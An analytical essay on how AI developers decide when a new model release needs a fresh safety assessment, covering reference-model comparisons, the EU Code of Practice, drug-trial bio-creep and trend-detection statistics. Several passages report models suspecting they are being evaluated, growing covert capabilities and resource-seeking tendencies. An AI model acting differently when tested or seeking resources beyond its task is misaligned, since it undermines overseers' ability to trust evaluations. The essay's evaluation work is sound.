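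A developer can also describe the same model very differently by comparing it with a different model. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic describes the model as a major step up from Opus 5 and as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026).

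With one attempt per task and no pairing, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 would be statistically significant if the test had more than about 160 independent tasks, and the gap between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 if it had more than about 90. Wang counted fewer than 100 tasks in an earlier version of the test. Anthropic warned that small differences in benchmark scores no longer reliably reflect differences in real use, and that Opus 5.5's advantage over Fable 5.1 was smaller in practice than on benchmarks. The warning applies equally to safety cases, where a small benchmark difference may understate a difference in real use.

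Comparisons also assume that both models behave in the test as they would outside it. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a new model recognises that it is being tested and the earlier model did not, even a large paired comparison may be biased.

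### When a developer must assess again

Developers once had rules that required a new assessment whether or not anyone had detected a gain. Anthropic's first RSP, in 2023, called for one after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for efficiency improvements) and every three months to account for fine-tuning and better tools. A 2024 revision kept the fourfold threshold and allowed up to six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements before a new assessment. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for one at every doubling of effective compute.

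These triggers can't drift as comparisons between successive models do. Anthropic's 2024 rule counted from the last comprehensive assessment, so five small releases counted as much toward the limit as one release with the same total increase. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would increase fourfold in about seven months and sixfold in about nine. At Anthropic's recent pace of a release date every four weeks, a six-month limit would cover six or seven releases.

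The weakness of these triggers is that effective compute measures inputs, not capability. Estimating it requires judging how much algorithms have improved, and the same fourfold increase could produce a large gain or almost none. A developer could also find a sudden jump in capability before any trigger required it to test for one.

Google DeepMind dropped its fixed evaluation schedule in a 2025 revision, which called for regular evaluations with alert thresholds. These were set low enough to give warning before a dangerous capability arrives. Because the thresholds are fixed, a series of small gains would eventually cross one. OpenAI's 2025 revision covered every new frontier model it planned to release, and incremental updates when their gains were unexpectedly significant. The rule for incremental updates works only if someone detects the gain.

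In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its triggers with periodic Risk Reports, which cover all its models in depth, and a rule for releases between reports. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than the reference models, Anthropic must publish an analysis of how it changes the risks. "Significantly" is a matter of judgement, with no numerical threshold, and does not refer to statistical significance.

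The rule's effect depends on which earlier models count as the reference. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview card described them as the models discussed in the last Risk Report, which would keep the baseline fixed until the next Risk Report. In May, its Opus 4.8 card quoted the rule as covering "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks". Under that wording, the baseline rises whenever Anthropic publishes a risk analysis, which it does with nearly every system card, sometimes voluntarily. A series of small gains could then pass without ever triggering the rule. Anthropic does not list the difference as a policy change, so the April description may have been a loose paraphrase.

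The Risk Reports partly make up for this. Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 still referred to the February report, and the next report came in August. Six releases fell between the two reports, about as many as the old six-month limit would have allowed.

A developer can also compare new models with a named earlier model. Anthropic made one commitment that applies to all future frontier models exceeding the capabilities of Opus 4.5. Anthropic first repeated it in the Opus 4.6 card without the word "frontier", then corrected the wording to match the original. The word adds a moving baseline to the fixed one, so a model could far exceed Opus 4.5 and still be exempt because a stronger model already existed.

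### The European rule

The European Union has a more explicit rule in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a safe reference model, separately for each systemic risk.

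To serve as a reference, a model must have gone through the chapter's full process of risk assessment and mitigation, or have been on the market before the chapter appeared. The developer must know enough about its design and behaviour, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then qualifies if three conditions hold:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
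- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than the reference model's, or equal within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models would be likely to raise the risk.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin to allow for unreliable benchmarks and missing information about the reference.

Independent outsiders don't need to evaluate a qualifying model for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models.

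The requirement that all the scores be no higher can be hard to meet even when the new model is no more capable. If a developer ran ten benchmarks on two equally capable models, with independent errors and no margin, the new model would score lower on all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. The Code does not specify the size of a negligible margin, so the margin's effect depends on what the developer chooses. The table assumes a margin of two standard errors of the gap between the models' scores.

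| True gain on every benchmark | Chance that the new model qualifies |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Half a standard error | 50% |
| One standard error | 18% |
| Two standard errors | 0.1% |

A gain of one standard error on all ten benchmarks has little chance of being significant on any single one, but the rule would detect it about four times in five. The rule does much worse when a gain is narrow. A new model that was one standard error better on just one benchmark would still qualify 68% of the time, only 11 points less often than a model identical to the earlier one.

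Defining the margin in standard errors also rewards small tests. For scores near 50%, two standard errors of an unpaired gap are about 14 points on a 100-question benchmark and 3 points on a 2,000-question one. A developer that ran the smaller test could release a much more capable model under the same rule. Setting the margin in points before testing would avoid this, because a small test would then make it harder for a model to qualify.

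Developers can chain these comparisons only if a model that skipped outside evaluation still counts as having completed the full process. That model can then serve as the next reference, and a small gain can get through each comparison. Otherwise, every new model is compared with one that went through the whole process or one from before July 2025, so the margins don't accumulate.

The Code also covers reference models that turn out to be less safe than the developer thought. If a model loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or carry out the assessments it skipped. Anthropic similarly had to revise its view of its own models. In July, it rated Opus 5's alignment risk, the risk of harm from a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, as very low, the same rating it had given Fable 5. By September, it had raised its rating of that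 risk from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. New evidence about how its models behaved prompted the change, rather than a comparison of a new model with the last one.

### The case for a reference model, and the case against

The best argument for comparing a model with an earlier one is that it can save expert time. Sixteen people took part in each of the two expert scenarios for Mythos 5.2, and each task had a 16-hour limit. If everyone used the full time, that was 512 hours of specialist work for one model, before any grading. Anthropic said it may skip such trials for models that don't push the frontier because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Sonnet 5 trailed Mythos 5 on every automated AI research test, so skipping the trials for it probably lost little useful information.

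Comparison also helps a developer focus on what is new. If it already has a detailed argument that one model is acceptably safe, it can look for the parts that the next model weakens. Anthropic does this for alignment risk. In the Fable 5.2 card, it noted that stronger covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without being caught, weakened some of its supporting claims, but concluded that the overall judgement had enough other support. The August Risk Report also claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. A track record like this is real evidence that a fresh assessment should not ignore. The same report lists the main reason for caution, which is that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

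thezvi approves of the format but fears that it will keep old arguments alive too long, "as each marginal change is written off". This could happen even if every judgement were reasonable. If an argument can survive a slight weakening, and each new model weakens it slightly, no single release gives a reviewer a reason to abandon it. To prevent this, a developer has to state in advance what total weakening would be too much, and measure it from the original assessment. thezvi's repeated question about what result would have changed Anthropic's mind is a request for exactly that.

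Assessing every release from scratch may be impractical at the current pace, as thezvi accepts. Comparing each new model with a fixed reference would take much less work. A developer could run the same old model alongside the newest one on the same tests, which adds one model to the test run, and reserve expert trials for when the total gain passes a set limit. Saturated tests make this harder, because a suite that no longer separates recent models can't measure how much they have improved on an old one.

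In the registration document for its planned share sale, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic warned that it may not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it has happened. Its threshold for AI research applies when the company observes or expects a specified acceleration. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. thezvi thinks Mythos 5.2 had already crossed it. Still, a rule that includes expectations lets a developer act on a trend before any single release confirms it.

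## Chained comparisons in drug trials

Drug regulators faced a version of this problem before AI developers did. When a good treatment for a deadly disease already exists, doctors can't ethically give half the patients in a trial a placebo, so they compare a new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug must be no more than a set margin worse than the existing drug. It doesn't have to work better, since it may have other advantages, such as fewer side effects.

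### How a chain of acceptable drugs can reach zero

The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for how much worse the new drug is than the old one. The drug passes if the whole interval lies below the margin. If the margin is 1 point and the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9, the new drug is significantly worse and still passes. A drug that shows no significant difference can fail if the trial is small, because a small trial gives a wide interval that can extend past the margin.

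*Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how to set the margin. One example is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Placebo-controlled trials had shown that the older drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA used the lower bound to be cautious and decided that a new drug could lose at most half of that benefit. The reteplase trial therefore had to rule out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

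When each accepted drug becomes the comparator for the next one, losses in effectiveness can add up, which is known as bio-creep. After $k$ trials with the same margin $M$, the latest drug can be worse than the first by up to $kM$, even if every trial reached the right answer. With a margin of 1.05 points, the third drug after streptokinase could have a death rate 3.15 points higher than streptokinase's, which would be worse than placebo. If each margin is instead half of the current comparator's effect, the benefit can halve at every step but never reaches zero.

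A drug that is worse by the full margin passes only 2.5% of the time, so three in a row would pass in about one of 64,000 chains. But a trial big enough to pass an equally good drug 90% of the time would also pass a drug that loses a quarter of the margin 68% of the time. Eight such losses in a row, which add up to two full margins, would all pass in about 5% of chains. With larger trials, where the margin is six standard errors instead of 3.2, all eight would pass in about 96% of chains. Larger trials are better at rejecting losses bigger than the margin, but they also pass more of the smaller ones.

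### A simulation of eleven trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of eleven trials to see how often this would happen. The first trial compared a drug with placebo, and patients on placebo suffered the event under study, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, each testing a new drug with a random true effect. A new drug passed if it kept at least half the effect of the drug it was tested against. They ran 1,000 series for each combination of settings and counted the series in which an ineffective drug passed, meaning one with a placebo-to-drug event rate ratio of 1.10 or less.

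| Conditions | Series that approved an ineffective drug, worst setting |
|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant between trials | 6% |
| Effects vary randomly between trials | 13% |
| Effects decline steadily | 16% |
| Effects decline, and new drugs tend to be worse than the current one | 23% |
| The same, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the comparator | 44% |

In many settings with constant effects, no ineffective drug was approved in any series. Bio-creep was rare there partly because each test kept a link to the original placebo trial. The researchers estimated every drug's benefit over placebo by adding up the comparisons along the chain, including their accumulated uncertainty. A test based only on the gap to the last drug would lack that link. The choice of comparator mattered much less. Results were almost the same whether the researchers chose the approved drug with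 the highest estimated effect or the one that would make it easiest for a useless drug to pass.

The link fails when the comparator no longer works as well as it did in its own trial. In the declining case, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell from 95% to 45% over the series, so a new drug that matched the comparator got credit for a benefit that had partly disappeared. Larger trials helped less when effects declined. Continuing each trial until 500 patients had suffered the event, instead of 100, cut the worst rate from 6% to 1% with constant effects, but only from 16% to 10% with declining ones.

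Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined one declining case, in which 19 of 1,000 series approved an ineffective drug. In those 19, the first trial had usually overestimated the first drug's effect by more than it did in the other series, and the median series approved an ineffective drug at the ninth trial. Similarly, a lucky score for the first model in a series of releases could hide later gains.

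### What real trials show

Finding out how often bio-creep has happened is harder. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, collected non-inferiority trials registered over a seven-year period to estimate how the true effects of new drugs compare with those of their comparators. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, cites earlier reports of wide margins in published trials and suggests that researchers may choose them to avoid the cost of very large trials. Wide margins make bio-creep possible, but they don't show that it occurred. If new drugs are on average as good as the old ones, treatments will not get steadily worse, whatever the margin.

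Careless trials can also lead to bio-creep. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients cross over to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Crossing over makes the two groups' results more alike, which makes it harder for a new drug to pass an ordinary trial but easier to pass a non-inferiority trial. Saturated benchmarks and tight token budgets similarly make models' scores more alike.

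The FDA recommends a comparison drug with a well-defined effect, ideally one measured in placebo-controlled trials. It advises researchers to calculate that effect cautiously from all the relevant trials, including failed ones, and to check that patients and care have not changed too much since. US regulations require the trial report to assess whether the study could have detected a difference, because two drugs can also look similar if neither worked.

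*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on trials of the comparator against placebo, not just on its result in a later comparison. In research on how long a treatment should last, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids chained comparisons by testing all the durations in one trial.

### Testing for equivalence

A standard way to show that two things are nearly the same is to run two one-sided tests. Suppose a new model scores 1 point higher than the old one, the standard error of the gap is 2 points, and the evaluator has set a margin of 3 points in advance. An ordinary test gives $z = 0.5$ and a p-value of 0.62, so the gain is not significant. The equivalence test has three steps:

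1. Assume that the new model is really 3 points worse. The measured gap is 4 points above that, or 2 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that high 2.3% of the time, so the evaluator rejects the assumption.
2. Assume that the new model is really 3 points better. The measured gap is 2 points below that, or 1 standard error. Chance would produce a gap that low 16% of the time, so the evaluator can't reject the assumption.
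3. Declare the models equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05. Here one is 0.16, so the test fails.

The 90% confidence interval, −2.3 to 4.3, leads to the same conclusion because it extends beyond the 3-point margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter and requires the 95% interval to lie within the margin.

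With a standard error of 2 points, no result could have passed this test, because even a measured gap of zero has a 90% interval from −3.3 to 3.3. An 80% chance of passing when the models really are equal requires a standard error of about 1 point, which takes nearly four times as many questions.

### A 2-point allowance over ten releases

An evaluator worried only about dangerous gains can skip step 1 and test only whether the new model is too much better. Suppose each release really adds 1 point and the evaluator allows gains of up to 2 points. The table shows how often a release would pass this test, compared with a rule that clears any release without a significant gain over the last version.

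| Standard error of the gap | Passes if there is no significant gain | Passes only if the gain is shown to be under 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 93% | 13% |
| 0.75 points | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 points | 2% | 99% |

Noise makes the "no significant gain" rule easier to pass and the equivalence rule harder to pass, so the equivalence rule gives a reason to measure carefully. The error in the middle row is achievable, since it is roughly the error estimated earlier for closely related models that answer 500 questions ten times each.

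With a very precise test, though, the equivalence rule has the same weakness as a chain of drug trials. At a standard error of 0.25 points, ten releases with a total gain of 10 points would all pass about 91% of the time. In principle, an allowance of 2 points per release permits a gain of 20 points over ten releases.

The same allowance measured from a fixed baseline permits only 2 points in total. The first release would almost certainly pass. The second, 2 points above the original, would pass 5% of the time, and the third almost never. If a release failed, the developer would have to assess it in full, after which it could become the new baseline.

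Percentage margins don't solve the problem for AI models. In a chain of drugs, a margin set as a share of the current effect shrinks as the effect does. When capability is rising, the margin grows with it, and gains of 10% per release compound to a factor of 2.6 over ten releases.

### Calibrated instruments for language models

Equivalence tests have started to appear in research on language models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. A second language model rated the answers on a seven-point scale. Before the run, Kaplan set 0.3 points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

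The unmodified model answered each of 220 prompts twice. Both sets of answers came from the same model, so any measured difference between them was noise. The difference in this null test was −0.05 points, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.08. A version compressed to 4 bits per weight was equivalent to the original within the margin, but a 3-bit version was not.

Kaplan also included a method of running the model that should, in theory, leave the quality of its answers unchanged. For one model, the measured difference was −0.14, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. This was statistically significant but well within the margin, so an evaluator who checked only for significance would have treated a tiny difference as a problem. Kaplan also included versions with known losses, which do some of the job of a placebo group by showing whether the test can tell a worse model from a better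 one. The test did detect the losses, although they were about twice as large as predicted.

In October, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adapted the method to measure changes in a model's tendencies rather than its capability, such as whether it seeks more resources than its task needs. In the null test, 40 model configurations answered each question twice, and on the resource-seeking questions 2 of the 40 confidence intervals excluded zero, as chance would predict. The smallest change the test could reliably detect on those questions ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings.

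The October study kept the equivalence test but did not fix its margin in advance. Kaplan had treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments, but reported the smallest range that contained each 90% interval and left readers to judge whether it was narrow enough. This is less open to abuse than choosing a margin after seeing the results and declaring a pass. It still can't serve as a release rule, because a release rule needs a limit that the developer can't adjust later.

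An equivalence result can be misleading if it covers only one setting. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with the same model trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their rates of acceptable answers to the resource-seeking questions were within 3 points of each other. With reasoning switched off, the rate for the model trained on mostly harmful advice was 30 points lower.

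### Where the comparison with medicine fails

AI evaluators have some advantages over drug researchers. Two models can answer exactly the same questions, whereas each patient usually receives only one of the treatments, which is why researchers randomise patients. There is also no ethical barrier to running an old model again, so evaluators rarely need to rely on a chain of comparisons. If the developer still has the original reference model, evaluators can measure how it performs under today's conditions. Drug researchers usually have to assume how their original comparator would perform.

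Medicine is better protected in other ways. The FDA's guidance on margins is not binding, but the agency reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve each drug. AI developers mostly choose their own margins, even under the EU's rule on similar models.

The most important difference between drugs and AI models is the direction of change. A new drug may be better or worse than the old one, so small losses can cancel out, whereas developers train each new model to be more capable, so the gains mostly add up. In the simulation, bio-creep was most common when each new drug tended to be worse than the current one, which is a pessimistic assumption for medicine. For AI models, a steady shift in one direction is the usual expectation, and at Anthropic's recent pace ten releases take about nine months.

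Failure also has milder consequences for an AI model than for a drug. A drug that fails its non-inferiority trial may never reach patients, so a very strict margin could keep useful treatments from them. A model that fails an equivalence test only needs a fuller assessment before release, so its developer can use a much stricter margin than a drug company can.

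## Tracking a trend against a fixed earlier baseline

A developer can also compare a new model with the trend across its earlier models, instead of with a single reference model. If capability has risen by about 14 points a year for two years, the next model should score close to what that trend predicts. A score far above that is evidence that progress has sped up. Anthropic began making this comparison with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its threshold for automated AI research concerns AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and testing for that requires measuring the rate of progress.

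### How Anthropic calculates the slope ratio

Anthropic calculates the slope ratio, the recent rate of improvement divided by the earlier one, on a modified version of Epoch AI's capability index, which it calls the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The calculation has five stages:

1. Combine the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic.
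2. Fit the index to all of them at once, so that internal and public results share a scale.
3. Take the best configuration of each Anthropic model and discard any model that did not beat all the earlier ones. The models left are the frontier.
4. Choose one frontier model as the breakpoint, then fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
5. Divide the late slope by the early slope.

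A ratio of 1 means the rate has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

A single unusually good model can produce that whole range. In its card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the old trend at 13.6 points a year, based on eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, and Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was about 1.0 above it. If the old rate is $b$ points a year and the newest model is $J$ points above the line, then a late segment lasting $T$ years gives a ratio of roughly

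$$1 + \frac{J}{bT}$$

How much the rate appears to have increased depends on how much time the same 5.8 points are divided by. With a breakpoint at Opus 4.6, 61 days before Mythos Preview, the new rate is 3.6 times the earlier one. With a breakpoint at Opus 4.5, 134 days before, it is 2.2 times, and with a six-month segment it is 1.9 times.

The shortest segment is also the noisiest. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the slope between two models released 61 days apart has a standard error of 17 points a year, which is larger than the old slope.

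Anthropic computes its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These bars probably understate how much the choice of benchmarks matters, because any two subsets share at least 60% of all the benchmarks. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, the refits would scatter by half the true standard error ($\sqrt{0.2/0.8} = 0.5$). However, the choice of benchmarks affects all the models together, so part of the error cancels when an evaluator compares one model with another. thezvi thinks the measurements mostly have much less error than the official bars suggest.

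Anthropic also recalculated the ratio after removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It called the ratio relatively stable, but concluded a few pages later that the size of the bend varied significantly with such changes. In a more useful check, it refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available at the time. This tests whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears, in which case the break at Mythos Preview would be unremarkable. Anthropic didn't publish the results of that check with the ratios.

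### Whether AI caused the bend

Even a ratio well above 2 would not cross Anthropic's threshold unless AI had caused the acceleration. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that it had not:

- The people who made the advances behind Mythos Preview said in interviews that AI models had given them no significant help.
- The slope looks backward. Any help from AI would have come from the models before Mythos Preview, so the bend says nothing about what Mythos Preview itself can do for research.
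- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so overall progress speeds up by much less.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic said it could not publish the details and shared them only with external reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that the fourth reason is weaker than it looks, because the company followed up only on positive claims and so could find only overstatements.

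The third can be roughly checked. Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take about ten times the fourfold productivity gain it observed, or around 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, this estimate implies a power of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain speeds progress up by about 30%. That is far short of doubling, but it depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

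Analysts also disagree about which models belong in the trend. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, reports an analysis by Ramez Naam, a technology writer, who found that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend but not the trend across all developers. On this reading, Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's and moved narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the analysis was meaningful. thezvi preferred to compare Claude models with each other, since any weakness that holds Claude back on the index should affect each version similarly. That is a good reason to use one developer's models when testing whether that developer has accelerated, but the trend across all developers is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the world has more dangerous models than expected.

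### From a jump to a change of slope

Anthropic kept reporting the index after April, and its interpretation changed. The intervals and benchmark counts in the table come from Anthropic. The scores for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*, which cites Anthropic's card. Anthropic published the distances from the old trend for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The other distances are estimates made by extending that trend at 13.6 points a year.

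| Released | Model | Index (95% interval) | Benchmarks | Points above old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) | | 5.8 |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | | 1.0 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 11 | about 1 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 67 | about 6 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 40 | about 5 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | 46 | about 5 |

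In June, Anthropic argued that a lasting acceleration would have put Mythos 5 further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview had been. Mythos 5 was about the same distance above it, so Anthropic concluded that progress had resumed at the old rate from a higher starting point. METR, which ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, also thought its results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, though the tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on the model's capability.

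In July, Anthropic noted that Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, but said the evidence was not conclusive. By September, it called the Mythos Preview jump a one-time event that had shifted the whole trend line upward.

In November, Anthropic reversed this for Mythos 5.2. According to the card, as quoted by thezvi, a change of slope fitted the scores better than a one-time jump. The slope ratio was 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of the 100 refits gave a ratio of 2 or more. The interval excludes 1 by a wide margin, so the evidence that Anthropic's progress accelerated is strong. It is unclear whether the rate of progress doubled, and thezvi objects that a developer can't treat a threshold of 2 as uncrossed on these numbers. An equivalence test would require the whole interval to be below 2.

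If the gain was a one-time jump, the distance above the old trend line should stay constant, whereas a change of slope would make it keep growing. From April to September the distance was flat or slightly falling. thezvi described the gain from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 as almost a full doubling in the chance of success, or a little under five points by thezvi's conversion. On the old trend, the expected gain over the 69 days between them was 2.6 points, so Mythos 5.2 would be about 7 points above the line. If that estimate is right, much of the evidence for a change of slope comes from one release, and the next release or two could easily reverse the interpretation again.

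thezvi also cites an estimate by METR that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. The closeness to 1.88 is a coincidence of two different measures. METR estimated the contribution of AI to research, for an internal model that Anthropic had not released, while the slope ratio counts faster progress from any cause.

### Why acceleration is hard to detect

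Detecting a change in the rate of progress takes much more data than detecting progress. Suppose each release adds one standard error to the score. A line through eight releases has an expected z of 6.5, so an evaluator would detect the progress almost every time. Now suppose that the gain per release doubles halfway through, and the evaluator fits one line to the first four models and another to the last four. Each slope has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{5}$, where $s$ is the standard error of one score, so the difference between the slopes has an expected z of

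$$\frac{2s - s}{s\sqrt{2/5}} = 1.58$$

The evaluator would detect the doubled rate only about 35% of the time.

| Models on each side | Power to detect a doubled rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 35% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 6 | 84% |

The evaluator would need nine or ten models on each side to detect a 50% rise with similar power. The ratio is even less certain than the difference because its denominator is a noisy slope. With four models on each side and a measured ratio of 2, the 95% interval runs from 0.85 to 16. Anthropic's early segment has eight models, so most of the uncertainty in its ratio comes from the late slope.

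Anthropic wrote in April that its historical trend had been steady enough for a meaningful departure to be detectable. That was true for a jump of 5.8 points, but not for a change of slope in the months that followed. If the rate had doubled from Mythos Preview onward, Mythos 5 would have scored only about 2.4 points higher than at the old rate, because the two models came out 63 days apart. The standard error of the gap between their scores is about 2.7 points, so there was roughly a 14% chance of detecting the doubling. Finding Mythos 5 on the shifted trend was therefore weak evidence against compounding acceleration, and Anthropic's conclusion in June was too confident.

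The chance of detecting the same doubling had risen to about 40% by Mythos 5.1 in September and to about 75% by Mythos 5.2 in November. At this noise level, the calculation suggests a wait of seven months for this kind of evidence. A more precise index would shorten the wait. Releasing more models would also help, provided that the evaluator fits the lines to calendar time.

### Which period counts as the baseline

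The result also depends on which years the baseline covers. METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and 196 days over its whole series since 2019. Progress since 2024 is therefore more than twice as fast as the baseline that starts in 2019, but only about 1.5 times as fast as the one that starts in 2023. Both baselines include the fast period since 2024, so both ratios understate the acceleration.

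Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability instead of choosing one breakpoint from the scores. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The measures were Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on the models released over the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process.

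On the first three measures, curves that assumed accelerating progress predicted the later models better than those that assumed steady progress. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models began higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not give a precise growth rate. Their conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that filled in daily values between releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

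On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, possibly because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break in the trend. The other measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training can target them. Epoch warns that harder-to-check capabilities may not have accelerated as much.

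Epoch AI does not claim to have run a formal significance test. Its researchers dropped single models or blocks of data and checked whether a different curve ranked first. This is a reasonable safeguard against one odd model, but it can't show how often comparing eight curves would suggest acceleration in a series that had none.

Anthropic's trend starts with Opus 3 in early 2024, so it already includes much of the speed-up from reasoning models. Its ratio of 1.88 is a further increase on that faster rate.

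The baseline for a rate of improvement can drift, just as a reference model can. Suppose a series gains 1 point per release up to the eighth model, then 2 points per release for the next eight. If the evaluator always puts the breakpoint three models before the newest one, the early segment now covers thirteen models, including five from the fast period. Its fitted slope is 1.38, so the ratio of the recent slope to the early one is only 1.44, even though the rate has doubled. Anthropic's later charts prevent this by drawing the earlier trend line only through the models before Mythos Preview.

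### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative-sum chart is an older tool for catching small, lasting changes. E. S. Page, a British statistician, proposed it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. After each new score $x_t$, the evaluator calculates

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - x_0}{s} - k\right)$$

Here $x_0$ is the baseline score, $s$ is the standard error and $k$ is an allowance, the amount of excess that the evaluator ignores each time. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it. The evaluator raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit $h$. Small excesses add up even if none would be significant alone, while random ups and downs mostly cancel or fall within the allowance.

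The table gives the expected path, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$, for a series in which each release adds one standard error and the baseline is known exactly.

| Release | True excess over baseline | Added to the sum | Expected sum | Chance of an alarm by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | about 66% |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 8.0 | about 98% |

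The expected sum crosses the limit at the third release. Testing each version against the last would have an 11% chance of detecting any one of these steps. If capability never changed, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 336 releases, which is less than once every 20 years at Anthropic's recent pace.

Most of the benefit here comes from the fixed baseline rather than the summing. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever one score is more than 2.75 standard errors above the baseline, has the same false-alarm rate as the chart and would detect the trend in this series by the third release about 70% of the time. The chart is much faster at detecting a single small gain that lasts. If the gain is one standard error, the chart takes about 8 releases on average to raise the alarm, compared with 25 for the simpler rule.

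That sensitivity also makes the chart vulnerable to errors in the baseline score. If the evaluator measured the baseline model only once and it scored one standard error too low by chance, every later model would seem to have gained one standard error. The chart would raise an alarm after about 8 releases even if capability had not changed. The baseline score therefore needs many more runs than each later score.

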